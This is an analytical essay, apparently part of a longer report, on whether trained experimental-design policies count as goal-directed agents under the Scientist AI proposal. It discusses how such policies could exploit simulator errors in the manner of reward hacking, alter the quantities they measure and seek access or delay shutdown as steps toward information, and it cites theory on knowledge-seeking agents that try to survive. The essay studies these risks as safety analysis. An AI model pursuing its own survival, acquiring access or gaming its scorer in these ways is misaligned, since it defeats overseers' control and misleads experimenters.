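In economics and computer science, a rational agent is anything that chooses as though it had beliefs and preferences and took the action with the highest expected utility. A trained design policy is an agent by this definition, because it chooses designs, its choices reflect a prior, and training has pushed them towards the highest expected information. But the definition also covers the conventional loop, an ordinary statistical program that few people worry about. Bengio and colleagues cite the definition in the 2025 proposal and add that agency involves more than maximizing expected utility. They use a three-part test, and a system can meet each part to a different degree.

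### The three pillars

Bengio and colleagues call affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence the three pillars of agency. They argue that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Their Scientist AI should have no goals and very few affordances.

Affordances are the actions open to a system and the changes those actions can cause. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, has none. A design policy's affordances are the designs it can choose from. In the search for hidden sources, these are sensor positions, and choosing one changes almost nothing except the data. A policy that decides which gene to switch off, or one that writes instructions to a laboratory in plain language, has more influence. Whoever sets up the experiment decides which designs are available, so the same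 type of network can have few affordances in one laboratory and many in another.

Even a design policy that picks from a short list of experiments has a freedom that the estimator should not have. Bengio and colleagues want exactly one correct output for each question, because a system with several equally good outputs could choose between them to influence events. Experimental designs are often equally informative. In the search for one source on a line, DAD's network takes its first measurement near −0.4. The prior is symmetric around 0, so a mirror-image strategy that starts near 0.4 would gather just as much information, and only chance in training determined which one the network learned. The choice is harmless here, but it might do harm if the tied designs were two drugs to test on a patient.

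The networks in the published tests have low intelligence. DAD's small network for the hidden-source problem, for example, can only place a sensor. Bengio and colleagues call such systems "narrow agentic AIs", and their examples include self-driving cars and robotic equipment for drug discovery. They accept that these systems are agents but think people might still operate them safely if their abilities are limited enough, perhaps with the Scientist AI as a guardrail. The language models that Hu and colleagues trained to search for documents are less narrow, so trained design policies are not always low in intelligence.

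### Is the history a persistent state?

Goal-directedness is the disputed pillar of agency. According to Bengio and colleagues, a system can pursue a goal only if it has a persistent state that tracks what it values. The estimator keeps no memory between questions, whereas a design policy receives its growing history of experiments at every step.

The history is arguably the wrong kind of state to make the policy an agent. It lists facts, such as the reading at a certain position, and contains no goal. The program clears the list after each series, before the next participant starts. Nothing in the list refers to the network itself or to the people who could switch it off, so it provides little of what Bengio and colleagues call situational awareness.

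The opposite argument seems stronger. The history is the kind of feedback that, according to the 2025 proposal, would turn the Scientist AI into an agent. The history only needs to supply evidence, not a goal, because any preference comes from the design policy's weights, which training has shaped to favour informative designs and which persist from one history to the next. The estimator's weights persist too, but they encode no preference if its training works as intended.

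*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents built from a predictive model and an outer program that holds the memory, runs the tools and determines when to stop. The paper attributes goal-oriented behaviour to the combination, regardless of how the inner model was trained. A design policy should therefore be judged as a whole loop of network, stored history and laboratory, even if a separate program stores the history. This loop has a persistent state during a series of experiments and loses most of it afterwards.

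Outside storage is useful in practice because people can read, edit or delete the history. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* classes the Scientist AI as a "bounded service", which gives advice while people keep control of the actions. A design policy fits that description if a scientist considers each suggestion before carrying it out, but not if the policy controls a robot directly.

Bengio and colleagues also say that, unlike a reinforcement learning agent trained in a simulated environment, the Scientist AI would have no explicit reward, maintain many hypotheses, store no record of ongoing interactions, and answer all kinds of questions, not only how to reach a goal. By these criteria, a DAD policy is mostly like the reinforcement learning agent, because it is trained with an explicit reward, has a record of the interaction so far, and answers only the question of what to do next.

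### Does a design policy prefer some outcomes to others?

Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A two-category image classifier trained in the standard way to give accurate probabilities is not goal-directed, but it acquires a preference if its developers count errors on one category twice as heavily.

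By this standard a design policy can look as neutral as the standard classifier. Its score is the information gained about the true value of θ, whatever that value is. A policy that chooses medical tests scores the same for establishing that a patient is ill as for establishing, equally firmly, that she is healthy. Swapping the labels of the two hypotheses throughout the prior and the model would not change the score. Some values of θ are easier to identify and bring higher scores, but the policy cannot affect which value is true, since moving a sensor doesn't move the source.

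However, the same policy is not neutral about what happens. Training favours a series of experiments that locates the sources over one that leaves them hidden, so the policy picks designs that make locating them more likely. A classifier can improve its score only by changing its predictions, so a scoring rule can be neutral for it. The same rule is not neutral for a design policy, because the policy improves its score by changing which data arrive.

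The dispute is over whether knowledge counts as an outcome in the environment. If it does, a design policy is goal-directed in the same sense as a chess program. If it does not, the policy has no final preference about the world, but it can still prefer some states of the world as a means to knowledge. In the pendulum experiment, for example, DAD's policy gets the pendulum swinging because the readings are then more informative. A swinging pendulum is no better than a still one after the last reading, but until then the policy acts to bring about a particular physical state.

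The second reading is too narrow for safety purposes. Bengio and colleagues worry mainly about what agents would do as a means to their goals, such as gaining power, so a definition that ignores preferences about means would miss much of what it is meant to cover. A design policy should therefore count as goal-directed, with a goal that concerns what someone can infer and not which facts are true. The genetic-circuit policy, whose reward is protein, counts as goal-directed under either reading.

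### Knowledge-seeking agents

A decade before DAD, Orseau (2011) proposed an ideal agent with exactly this goal in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. The agent's only aim is to explore its world as well as possible, and Orseau placed it "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". Solomonoff induction is an idealized predictor that weighs every computable explanation of its data, giving more weight to shorter ones. AIXI is an idealized agent that uses such predictions to maximize a reward. The Scientist AI's predictor resembles Solomonoff induction, so connecting it to a design policy would move the system about halfway to AIXI.

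The theory starts from a utility agent, which picks actions to maximize the expected value of some function of its history. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, describes this as a generalization of a reinforcement learning agent, since the utility need not be a reward that arrives from outside. A knowledge-seeking agent is a utility agent whose utility measures learning. There are two main versions, and a doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the value function of each. In the notation used for DAD, the value of a policy π for the information-seeking version, given a history h, is

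V(π|h) = Σ p(θ|h) × KL( p(future|θ,π,h) ‖ p(future|π,h) )

The sum runs over all values of θ, each describing a possible environment. "Future" means the remaining observations before the horizon. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predictions of someone who knew θ would differ from those of someone who had only the history. According to the thesis, this value equals the expected fall in entropy. If the history is empty and the future is the complete series, the formula becomes I(π), the quantity DAD is designed to maximize. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) likewise expresses the value of a knowledge-seeking action sequence as the information that future sensor readings carry about the parameters.

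The entropy-seeking version uses

V(π|h) = E[−log p(future|π,h)]

This rewards any future that is hard to predict. The two versions agree if every environment is deterministic, but they differ when outcomes are noisy. The test that is right 90% of the time is worth 1 bit to an entropy-seeker but only 0.53 bits to an information-seeker, because the other 0.47 bits are noise. An information-seeker gains nothing from asking a participant to flip a coin or roll a die, while an entropy-seeker gains 1 bit from the coin and 2.58 bits from the die, which is more than it could gain from any yes-or-no question.

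Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter introduced the information-seeking version in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) to deal with noise. They show that their agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it never takes. It also avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

In this theory, an information-gain maximizer is an agent by definition, and DAD trains an approximation to one for a very small class of environments. The machine learning paper *Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (Bachman, 2016) uses the word in the same way, for neural networks trained, partly with reinforcement learning, to gather information efficiently. But in this theory anything that maximizes a utility function is an agent, so calling a policy an agent does not establish whether it is dangerous.

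#### Self-deception and survival

The theory also covers what such agents would do if they could interfere with their own inputs. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They compare four ideal agents, first with the box alone and then in a world that can also change or delete the agent's code.

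| Agent | What it maximizes | Use of the delusion box | If the world can alter its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward it observes | Feeds itself the highest reward | In the case analysed, the optimal version acts exactly like an agent that only tries to survive |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal achieved, the sooner the better | Produces those observations itself | Depends on the goal |
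| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its inputs | Feeds itself predictable inputs | Acts much like a survival agent, but needs information that the box hides |
| Knowledge-seeking | Environments ruled out by the data | Avoids constant use | Tries to survive, but only so that it can keep learning |

The knowledge-seeker would learn little from a permanent delusion because its own program determines what the box produces. It needs real observations to rule out further hypotheses about the world beyond the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that an agent of this kind may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. The prediction-seeker uses the box to replace its real observations with predictable ones, though it might seem the most passive of the four agents. An AI rewarded for accurate predictions over the long run has a reason to make its inputs easier to predict. Bengio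 and colleagues keep long-run accuracy out of the estimator's training for the same reason.

These results call for some caution because Ring and Orseau present them mostly as informal arguments, not proofs, and consider agents with unlimited computing power. Their knowledge-seeker is of the entropy-seeking type, and they assume deterministic environments, where the two types of knowledge-seeker coincide. In a noisy world, an entropy-seeker with access to a source of random static might well prefer observing the static to observing the real world.

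The attempt to survive is the more worrying result because it follows from a goal that sounds harmless. A switched-off agent learns nothing more. But the argument applies only to an agent whose hypotheses include its own code and the possibility of losing it, and DAD's simulator contains neither. Every simulated search runs to its full length whatever the network does, so training never rewards the network for keeping itself running.

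There is a faint parallel in the budget-limited experiments of Guo and colleagues. Looking one question further ahead helped, presumably in part because the planner saved some budget for later questions. In doing so, it extended its own series of questions to gain information, although it had no representation of itself.

### Three different claims about goals

Saying that a design policy "has the goal of gaining information" can mean that developers optimized it to gain information, that it behaves as if it sought information, or that it represents such a goal internally. Each claim can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

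DAD's training code contains the score, so it is clear that developers optimized the network for information. But the pendulum experiment shows that this kind of optimization is not enough to make something an agent. The fixed list of forces had the same objective as the trained policies and did about as well, yet a list of numbers is not an agent, since it receives no observations and contains no computation.

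A system can also behave as if it sought information without being trained to seek it. Suppose a researcher trains a network to copy the choices of the conventional loop. The training score measures only how accurately the network copies those choices, but a network that copied them well would choose informative experiments.

Reinforcement learning traditionally ties goals to reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, which identifies goals and purposes with maximizing the expected total of a reward signal that the system receives. Taken literally, this means a DAD policy has a goal during training but not in use, when it receives no reward. But the policy behaves the same way in both, so the literal reading is more useful for describing the network's history than for predicting what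 it will do.

### Measuring goal-directed behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. An observer who wants to know how strongly a system pursues a given utility function proceeds as follows:

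1. The observer describes how a system pursuing that utility would act at every level of competence, from random choice to perfection. At each level, this model policy is as random as its average utility allows.
2. The observer finds the level at which the model policy best predicts the system's real choices.
3. MEG is the improvement of those predictions over uniform guessing, measured in log-probability.

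For a single decision with n options, this gives

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d|s) − log(1/n)]

Here s is the situation, d is the choice, and π_β gives each choice a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β sets the level of competence. For a series of decisions, the terms are summed.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that smells cheese on its left or right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model does the same, and its average log-probability is −0.50. Uniform guessing gets −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

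MEG is provably zero for any utility that the system's decisions cannot affect. This result helps quantify the dispute about neutrality. In the example of the two test kits, a policy that looks up the serial numbers and then uses the good kit makes two decisions with three options each. If the utility is whether the patient has the disease, MEG is zero because no test changes that, so the policy is completely neutral about the disease. If the utility is the information gained about the disease, the policy is the only optimal one and gets the maximum score, 2 × log 3, or about 2.20 nats, so it is completely goal-directed about learning whether the patient has the disease.

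High performance can be weak evidence of a goal, though. MacDermott and colleagues tested a small grid world where an agent has to reach a target without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the optimal policy scored lower on goal-directedness toward it, because more policies would have succeeded. Similarly, a fixed plan does nearly as well as DAD on the death process, so doing well there is weak evidence that a policy pursues information. Good performance by adaptive policies in the search with 30 measurements should be much stronger evidence.

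The measure also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If the observer allows every possible utility function, any deterministic policy counts as perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. The observer can also miss a real goal by leaving out the variable it concerns. A high MEG for information would therefore not show that a policy pursues only information.

MEG would probably also give a high score to a nearly optimal list of forces for the pendulum, because it compares behaviour with a model and does not examine what produces the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that observing how a system responds to interventions could separate true goals from spurious ones. If someone altered the pendulum halfway through, a policy that reads the history could adjust its forces, while the list would stay the same.

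Design policies would be convenient to measure this way. Computing MEG requires running various policies in the environment, which is difficult in the real world but easy in the simulator used to train the network. The definition assumes a finite number of options, so continuous designs would have to be divided into discrete ones, and the size of the score would depend on how finely they were divided. MacDermott and colleagues ran their own experiments only in the grid world.

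### Evidence of planning inside networks

Researchers have to examine a network's internal activity to find out whether it represents a goal or a plan. They have made the most progress with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of what moves do. The paper counts a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

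Bush and colleagues first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. They were far more accurate than similar probes that received only the board. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets, often several moves ahead. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate, which is consistent with the network still working on its plan.

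Probes can detect information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's internal activity directly. In puzzles with a short route and a long one, they added signals meaning "never here" along the short route and a signal for a direction at the start of the long one. The network then solved the puzzle by walking the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer they altered. In puzzles where the two routes were for a box, the changes succeeded in 56% to 81% of attempts. Signals of similar strength from untrained probes succeeded in only 28% to 34% of attempts in the first kind of puzzle and 4% to 32% in the second.

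Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Certain sets of internal values, which they call path channels, mark the squares where a box or the player will move in a given direction. The weights extend these paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and obstacles cut off the routes that fail. Erasing what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing 37 non-path channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

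A network trained only on rewards can therefore develop an internal plan. Because the network builds this plan backwards from the targets, the plan contains something close to a represented goal. This makes it plausible that some design policies plan internally too. But Sokoban suits planning unusually well, and the network that plays it runs its three layers three times for every move and carries its internal activity over to the next move. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a second type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic network learns to plan in a generic environment.

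### Has anyone looked inside a design policy?

It is unclear whether anyone has looked inside a trained design policy. Foster and colleagues and their successors judge their networks by the designs they choose and the information they gather, which is evidence about behaviour. The closest case with internal evidence is *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which examines a network that sorts shapes into buckets under one of two hidden rules and uses feedback to work out which rule applies. Like a design policy, but on a small scale, the network acts, observes and adapts to something hidden. It learned to try one rule and switch if that failed. The study used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate features, and found features that matched both general concepts of the task and particular actions under a particular rule. It did not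 test whether changing these features changes the network's choices, or whether the network represents learning as a goal.

There is reason to doubt that DAD's look-ahead happens inside the network. The best evidence of look-ahead is the first measurement near −0.4 in the search on a line. But the history is empty before the first measurement, so the network returns the same position every time, in effect a constant stored in the weights during training. It can do this without planning, just as a chess player can play a memorized opening without calculating. Later designs depend on the readings and could involve some planning, but they could also come from learned rules, such as continuing a spiral until a reading is strong.

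When Zhao and colleagues added old records to DAD's history, its choices were worse than random. This is also evidence against an internal goal. A system that estimated the information in each option before choosing would be less likely to fail so badly, although a badly wrong posterior could also mislead a real planner. The claims about DAD's optimization and behaviour therefore have good support, but the claim that it has an internal goal has almost none.

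This doubt does not apply to every later policy. The tree search of Guo and colleagues meets all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions for planning. Anyone can confirm this by reading the code, where the goal is written as an explicit formula.

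## What could go wrong when a policy seeks information?

A design policy can score well and still mislead the experimenter, because the score comes from a simulator that may be wrong. Researchers have documented this kind of failure in experimental design. A policy might also change the thing it was supposed to measure, or have bad effects that its score doesn't count, though so far these two dangers are supported only by argument.

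### The broken instrument

Suppose a laboratory needs to know whether a sample is contaminated, and the odds are even. One instrument is right 90% of the time, so a reading has an expected information gain of 0.53 bits. A second instrument is broken, and its random readings carry no information about the sample. The simulator treats this instrument as perfect and so assigns its readings an expected gain of 1 bit. A policy trained in this simulator will learn to choose the broken instrument.

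The mistake can't be detected from the score. After one reading, Bayes' rule gives one of the two answers a probability of 1, so the computed uncertainty falls by exactly the predicted 1 bit, even though that answer is wrong half the time.

Trusting the broken instrument is also worse than not measuring. Suppose the simulator treats the instrument as right 99% of the time, which gives an expected gain of 0.92 bits. The readings are still random, so a single reading is equally likely to raise the true answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.99 or lower it to 0.01. On average, the logarithm of that probability falls by 2.33 bits. The expected gain is guaranteed not to be negative only when the model is correct.

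A simulator that included the possibility of a fault would do better. If the supposedly perfect instrument had a 20% chance of being broken in the simulator, its simulated readings would be right 90% of the time on average, and the two instruments would tie. The experimenter needs to give the possibility of a fault enough weight before training starts, but she doesn't need to know that the instrument is broken.

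### Designs that exploit the model's mistakes

It may seem like bad luck that the error was in the instrument the policy preferred. But Saravanan, Knowles and colleagues (2026), in *DiffBED*, show that maximizing expected information gain draws the search towards designs where the model is overconfident. They split the gain that the model predicts into three parts:

I(ξ) = I_true(ξ) + M(ξ) + (H[p(y|ξ)] − H[p_true(y|ξ)])

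I_true is the gain that a correct model would predict, and H is entropy. M is the model's overconfidence, meaning how much less predictable the outcome is, when θ is known, than the model assumes. The last part compares how unpredictable the outcome is under the model and in reality when θ is unknown.

For the broken instrument, I_true is 0. Under the model, anyone who knew the state of the sample could predict the reading with certainty, but the reading is in fact a coin flip, so M is 1 bit. For someone who doesn't know the state, the reading is a coin flip both under the model and in reality, so the last part is 0. The entire predicted gain of 1 bit therefore comes from overconfidence.

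Saravanan and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a search for a suspect's face. At each step, the program generates a set of images and an eyewitness indicates which look more like the suspect. A model predicts these answers using a neural network that summarizes an image's content. When the program maximized expected information gain directly, it produced meaningless pixel noise. The model confidently predicted how the eyewitness would respond to the noise, although nobody could answer reliably. After 50 steps, the posterior had settled on a wrong face instead of remaining uncertain.

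They compare this to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. To prevent it, they choose images that are both informative and realistic, as judged by a second network trained on real images. The resulting images were realistic and the search worked. But this remedy relies on the model being more accurate for realistic designs, and the model can still be wrong about a design that looks realistic, such as an experiment that uses a broken instrument.

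This is the clearest documented case of a search exploiting its own model, but the program chose each set of images greedily, without a trained policy. A policy trained on the same score would also be rewarded for exploiting the model's mistakes. It may also have more chances to find them, since DAD's training on the hidden-source problem ran about 100 million simulated searches. However, Saravanan and colleagues argue that the more numbers a design has, the harder it is to build a model that is accurate everywhere, and a sensor position on a plane has only two numbers, while an image can have hundreds of thousands.

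*On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* (Callahan and Catanach, 2026) shows that the designs ranked as most informative can amplify a model's bias and lead to confident but incorrect conclusions. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) reports that experiments chosen to support a decision can quickly produce confident decisions that unexpected conditions would overturn.

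### How much a wrong model costs

The table shows what happened when researchers deliberately made the data differ from the model. The first row measures the distance between the predicted and true distributions of outcomes, and the others measure the typical size of the errors. Lower is better in every row, but the numbers can't be compared between rows.

| Problem and fault | Standard method, correct model | Standard method, wrong model | Robust method, wrong model |
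|---|---|---|---|
| Blood samples, about half the readings too low | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Comparing baskets, about 40% of answers too low | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Comparing two groups, results more variable than assumed | – | 0.106 | 0.071 |
| Fitting a straight line, more extreme noise than assumed | – | 0.257 | 0.247 |

The first two rows come from *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025), which describes faulty equipment as a common source of such outliers. The paper's method gives less weight to suspicious data, both when updating the posterior and when scoring the next design. With blood samples, the robust update alone reduced the error from 0.52 to 0.40, and also choosing designs with the robust score reduced it to 0.37.

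But when the blood-sample model was correct, the robust method's error was 0.35, three times that of the standard method. Even with the faulty readings, the standard method did better on a second measure, the average size of the prediction errors. Barlas and colleagues give more weight to the first measure because it compares whole distributions.

Some model errors do little damage. In the search for two sources, the standard method did well when the noise was larger than the model assumed, but it struggled when about 30% of the readings were outliers. Unlike with the broken instrument, every design in these tests was equally likely to produce a faulty reading. The tests therefore measure how faults damage an experiment, not whether a search over designs favors those that produce faults.

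The last two rows come from *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* by Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026). They treat design as a game against an opponent who may distort the model up to a set limit, and they choose the design with the best worst case. The test with two groups involves dividing 100 subjects between them. Because the model was wrong, the standard method did hardly better than dividing the subjects at random, with an error of 0.106 compared with 0.109.

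The robust method reduced the error to 0.071, but with the settings that worked best, it put all 100 subjects in one group. It reduced the overall error by learning nothing about the other group, which would be a strange result for an experimenter who wanted to compare the two.

This method would not catch the broken instrument either. The opponent can make an unlikely outcome more likely only if the model gives it a nonzero probability. In the simulator, the instrument is perfect and never gives a wrong reading, so it keeps its full score of 1 bit however cautious the setting.

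A model can also assume the wrong kind of relationship. If a program assumes a straight line, the most informative measurements are at the two ends, because they determine the slope best. A program that measured only there would miss a curve in between. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, fitted a straight line to data from a curve, and also tested wrong models in the search for sources and the timing of blood samples. In the source search, the standard method's prediction error rose slightly as it gathered more data.

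Their remedy favours designs that resemble the conditions in which someone will later use the predictions, and designs where errors from having too little data tend to offset errors from the wrong model. It gave the best predictions in all three of their tests. But when Barlas and colleagues tried it on a straight-line problem with outliers, it scored 0.72, compared with 0.55 for the standard method (lower is better). So a remedy for one kind of error can do harm when the error is of another kind, and the experimenter may not know which kind she has.

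All these tests used greedy methods or single experiments. For trained policies, the best evidence is about what happens when the prior is wrong. *Step-DAD* includes a search for sources whose positions came from a different distribution than in training. As the two distributions grew more different, the information DAD gathered fell to almost zero, while the policy retrained during the experiment still gathered some. DAD uses its model both to simulate the histories it learns from and to score them, and it cannot correct either during the experiment.

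Retraining can correct a wrong prior but not a wrong description of an instrument, because the new training would use the same description. It would also start from a posterior that the faulty readings had already distorted.

### Changing the answer instead of finding it

The next danger would remain even if the model were perfect. Suppose a water tank was either clean or contaminated last night, with even odds. An inspector can either use a test that is right 90% of the time or drain the tank and refill it with clean water. The table shows how many bits of uncertainty each action removes.

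| Action | About the tank last night | About the tank now |
|---|---|---|
| Test the water | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Drain and refill | 0 | 1 |

Refilling the tank reveals nothing about last night and destroys the evidence, but it leaves no doubt about what is in the tank now. The better action depends on whether the score measures certainty about the tank's state last night or its state now. An engineer who only needs clean water might prefer the refill, but someone investigating an illness would need the evidence it destroys.

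The refill's value also depends on how the score measures the gain. The refill gets 1 bit if the score is the uncertainty before the action minus the uncertainty after it. It gets nothing under DAD's formula, which measures only what the observations reveal. Once the inspector has decided to refill the tank, she knows what will be in it, so she learns nothing by observing it. ALINE's reward, the rise in the log-probability of the true value, would give the refill 1 bit if someone applied it to a state that can change.

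Standard DAD avoids the problem more simply, because no design can change θ. Some newer policies change the system they study. In *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026), the policy sets the rate at which a patient receives a drug, which alters the concentration in the body. But its training score, like DAD's, measures the fall in uncertainty about fixed properties, in this case those that determine how the body handles the drug. Similarly, no push can change the mass or length of the pendulum in the earlier experiment. If the score had instead measured the fall in uncertainty about the pendulum's final position, the best choice might have been to let the pendulum come to rest.

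A detailed world model could include many things that an experiment can change. In a survey, the target might be a participant's opinion at the end of the session. If the model included the effect of questions on opinions, a leading question that brings nearly everyone to the same view could score better than a neutral one. DAD's usual model excludes this because it assumes that one question does not affect the answer to another. A Scientist AI that models causes and effects would not be limited by that assumption, so a target that doesn't specify a time, such as "whether the tank is contaminated", could be risky. Changing the target to "whether it was contaminated at midnight" would remove the reward for refilling the tank.

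This danger is still theoretical. None of the design policies discussed so far has reset the quantity it was supposed to learn, but doing so was impossible in their simulators.

### Costs that the score leaves out

Suppose an ordinary dose of a drug has an expected information gain of 0.80 bits, and a dose that makes patients ill has an expected gain of 0.81. A policy trained only to maximize information gain will choose the harmful dose, because harm has no effect on its score. A designer can subtract a penalty for harm from the score or remove dangerous doses from the policy's options, but only for harms she has thought of and can measure.

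The same applies to money, animals and laboratory time. Even the budget-aware planner of Guo and colleagues accounts only for the resources someone has specified. Researchers in neighbouring fields have developed methods that keep an experiment within safety limits with high probability, even when the limits must be learned. According to Guo and colleagues, methods for enforcing limits that change during a series of experiments remain largely unexplored.

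Knowledge can be harmful, but a policy rewarded for gaining information gets the same reward for a bit about which mutation makes a virus spread more easily as for a bit about the colour of a flower. Penalizing how the experiment is conducted would not fix this, because the harm comes from the result.

The risk of tampering that the Scientist AI proposal warns about depends partly on the simulator's accuracy. A forged record carries no information about the sample, so a policy gets no reward for forging one if the simulator represents the forgery correctly. Tampering is rewarded when the simulator represents altered data as good data. For example, the menu might include a setting that smooths a sensor's readings. If the simulator treats smoother readings as less noisy, the setting looks informative even when it erases the signal, and the policy could choose it and cause the same problem as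 the broken instrument.

### When gaining access becomes a useful step

Suppose a policy that looks ahead has a list of separate yes-or-no questions, each with even odds, and can run one test per step. An ordinary test gains 0.53 bits. The policy can instead spend the first step getting access to a perfect instrument. It gains no information from that step, but gains 1 bit at every later step.

With two steps, ordinary testing yields slightly more information than getting access, at 1.06 bits against 1. With three steps, getting access yields more, at 2 bits against 1.59, and with 30 steps it yields 29 against 15.9. A longer horizon also justifies more preparation. If getting access took ten steps, it would still yield more than ordinary testing in any series of 22 or more steps.

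Looking up the serial numbers of the two test kits has the same structure and is harmless. The risk depends on which preparatory steps the policy can take. Calibrating a sensor is harmless, but persuading a manager to release funds, using someone else's password or delaying a shutdown could also make later experiments possible, and a score based only on information does not distinguish these steps from calibration. Ideal knowledge-seeking agents are the extreme case, because they would try to survive in order to keep learning.

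A long horizon can produce this behaviour only if the step is among the policy's available actions, the training represents the step's benefits, and the training is good enough for the policy to learn them. The hidden-source policy fails the first condition because its only possible actions are sensor positions, and no position gives it a better sensor or a thirty-first measurement. Training it for a series of a thousand measurements would make it better at searching, but would not give it a way to acquire anything.

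Guo and colleagues' planner works within a budget. Every experiment costs zero or more and no action adds funds, so the planner can learn to save its budget but not to acquire more. A small change to the rules, such as adding an action that requests more funds, would remove this protection.

A more accurate simulator can make this danger worse. Accuracy removes the reward for choosing broken instruments and for most tampering. But if the simulator also represents laboratories, budgets and people, a policy could learn from it how access leads to information. A policy that pursued access for that reason would not be mistaken about the world.

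No design policy described so far has harmed a subject, tampered with data or tried to gain resources. This is weak evidence about more capable policies, because the experiments were simulated and the policies could rarely choose such actions. The risk is greatest for a policy that writes its experiments in ordinary language, since it can propose almost anything a laboratory can do. If the policy is built on a language model, it might also have learned from earlier training that money and access are useful, even if the simulator used to train it contains neither.

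## Which safety claims survive, and which designs would protect them?

Suppose a laboratory connects a policy like DAD's to a Scientist AI. The estimator supplies the probabilities used to train the policy in simulation, and the trained policy then picks 30 experiments in a row. A program stores the history and passes each design to whoever runs the experiment. The table shows whether each of six claims from the Scientist AI proposals holds for each part of this system.

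| Claim | Estimator | Policy | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no goals | Holds if training works as intended | Fails | Fails |
| Each query has one correct answer | Holds, except for impossible premises | Fails | Fails |
| Training is isolated from the world | Holds | Holds for DAD, fails for a policy updated on live results | Depends on what happens to the results |
| It keeps no memory between queries | Holds | Fails during a series | Fails during a series |
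| More computing power makes it safer | Holds, relative to its data and prior | Fails in general | Depends on whether the estimator improves faster than the search |
| A harm check stops dangerous outputs | Plausible for single answers | Misses some harm that builds up over a series | Same as for the policy |

### No goals

Using the estimator as a simulator doesn't change its weights, so it gains no goal from the policy's training. LawZero's case for the estimator depends partly on dangerous predictors being rare. In the 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor behind a guardrail could cause serious harm only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many queries. The paper assumes that few possible networks do this and that nothing in training favours them, and it proves that training is then unlikely to produce one.

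The argument doesn't apply to the policy, because the policy's training does favour coordinated choices. If a harmful plan consists of 20 particular yes-or-no choices, a random plan matches it about once in a million tries. But if those choices together lead to more information, the optimizer can find them the way it found the spiral search.

LawZero's defenders can reply that only the estimator has to be neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues already allow an untrusted generator, provided the estimator approves what it does, and a policy could take the generator's place. This saves a narrower claim, that the component judging the experiments is neutral about which one is run. However, an experiment is harder to judge than an argument. A checker can reject a proof by finding one false step, and the proof does no damage while it is being checked. To judge an experiment, the estimator has to forecast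 its effects, including what the policy will do next. The system's safety would therefore depend on the harm check.

Defenders can also say that a narrow agent is tolerable. Bengio and colleagues say this in the 2025 proposal, but they warn that narrow systems could collude. The reply seems sufficient for the hidden-source policy, a network with about 5,200 weights. If all it can do is position a sensor, nobody needs to prove that it has no goals. The reply is much weaker for a policy that writes its experiments in ordinary language.

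### One correct answer per query

For a given prior and data, there is only one posterior, but the best policy need not be unique. A reading depends only on the distance between the sensor and the source, so in the search for one source on a line, any policy π has a mirror image:

π′(h) = −π(−h)

Here −h is the history with every sensor position reflected across 0 and the readings unchanged. When the source is on the right, π′ takes the mirror image of the measurements π would take with the source on the left. Both sides are equally likely, so the two policies have the same expected information gain. They can be identical only if the first measurement is at 0. The network that Foster and colleagues trained starts near −0.4, so it differs from its mirror image. On a plane, if the prior is the same in every direction, every rotation of a policy is just as good, so there can be infinitely many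 best policies.

A developer cannot tell which of these policies it has by comparing scores. Foster and colleagues' 16 networks for the 30-measurement search scored almost the same but may have measured in different places.

This freedom grows with the number of experiments in the series. A policy with two equally informative options at each of 30 steps could follow more than a billion paths with the same score. In a capable network, a preference that nobody tested for could determine which path the policy takes.

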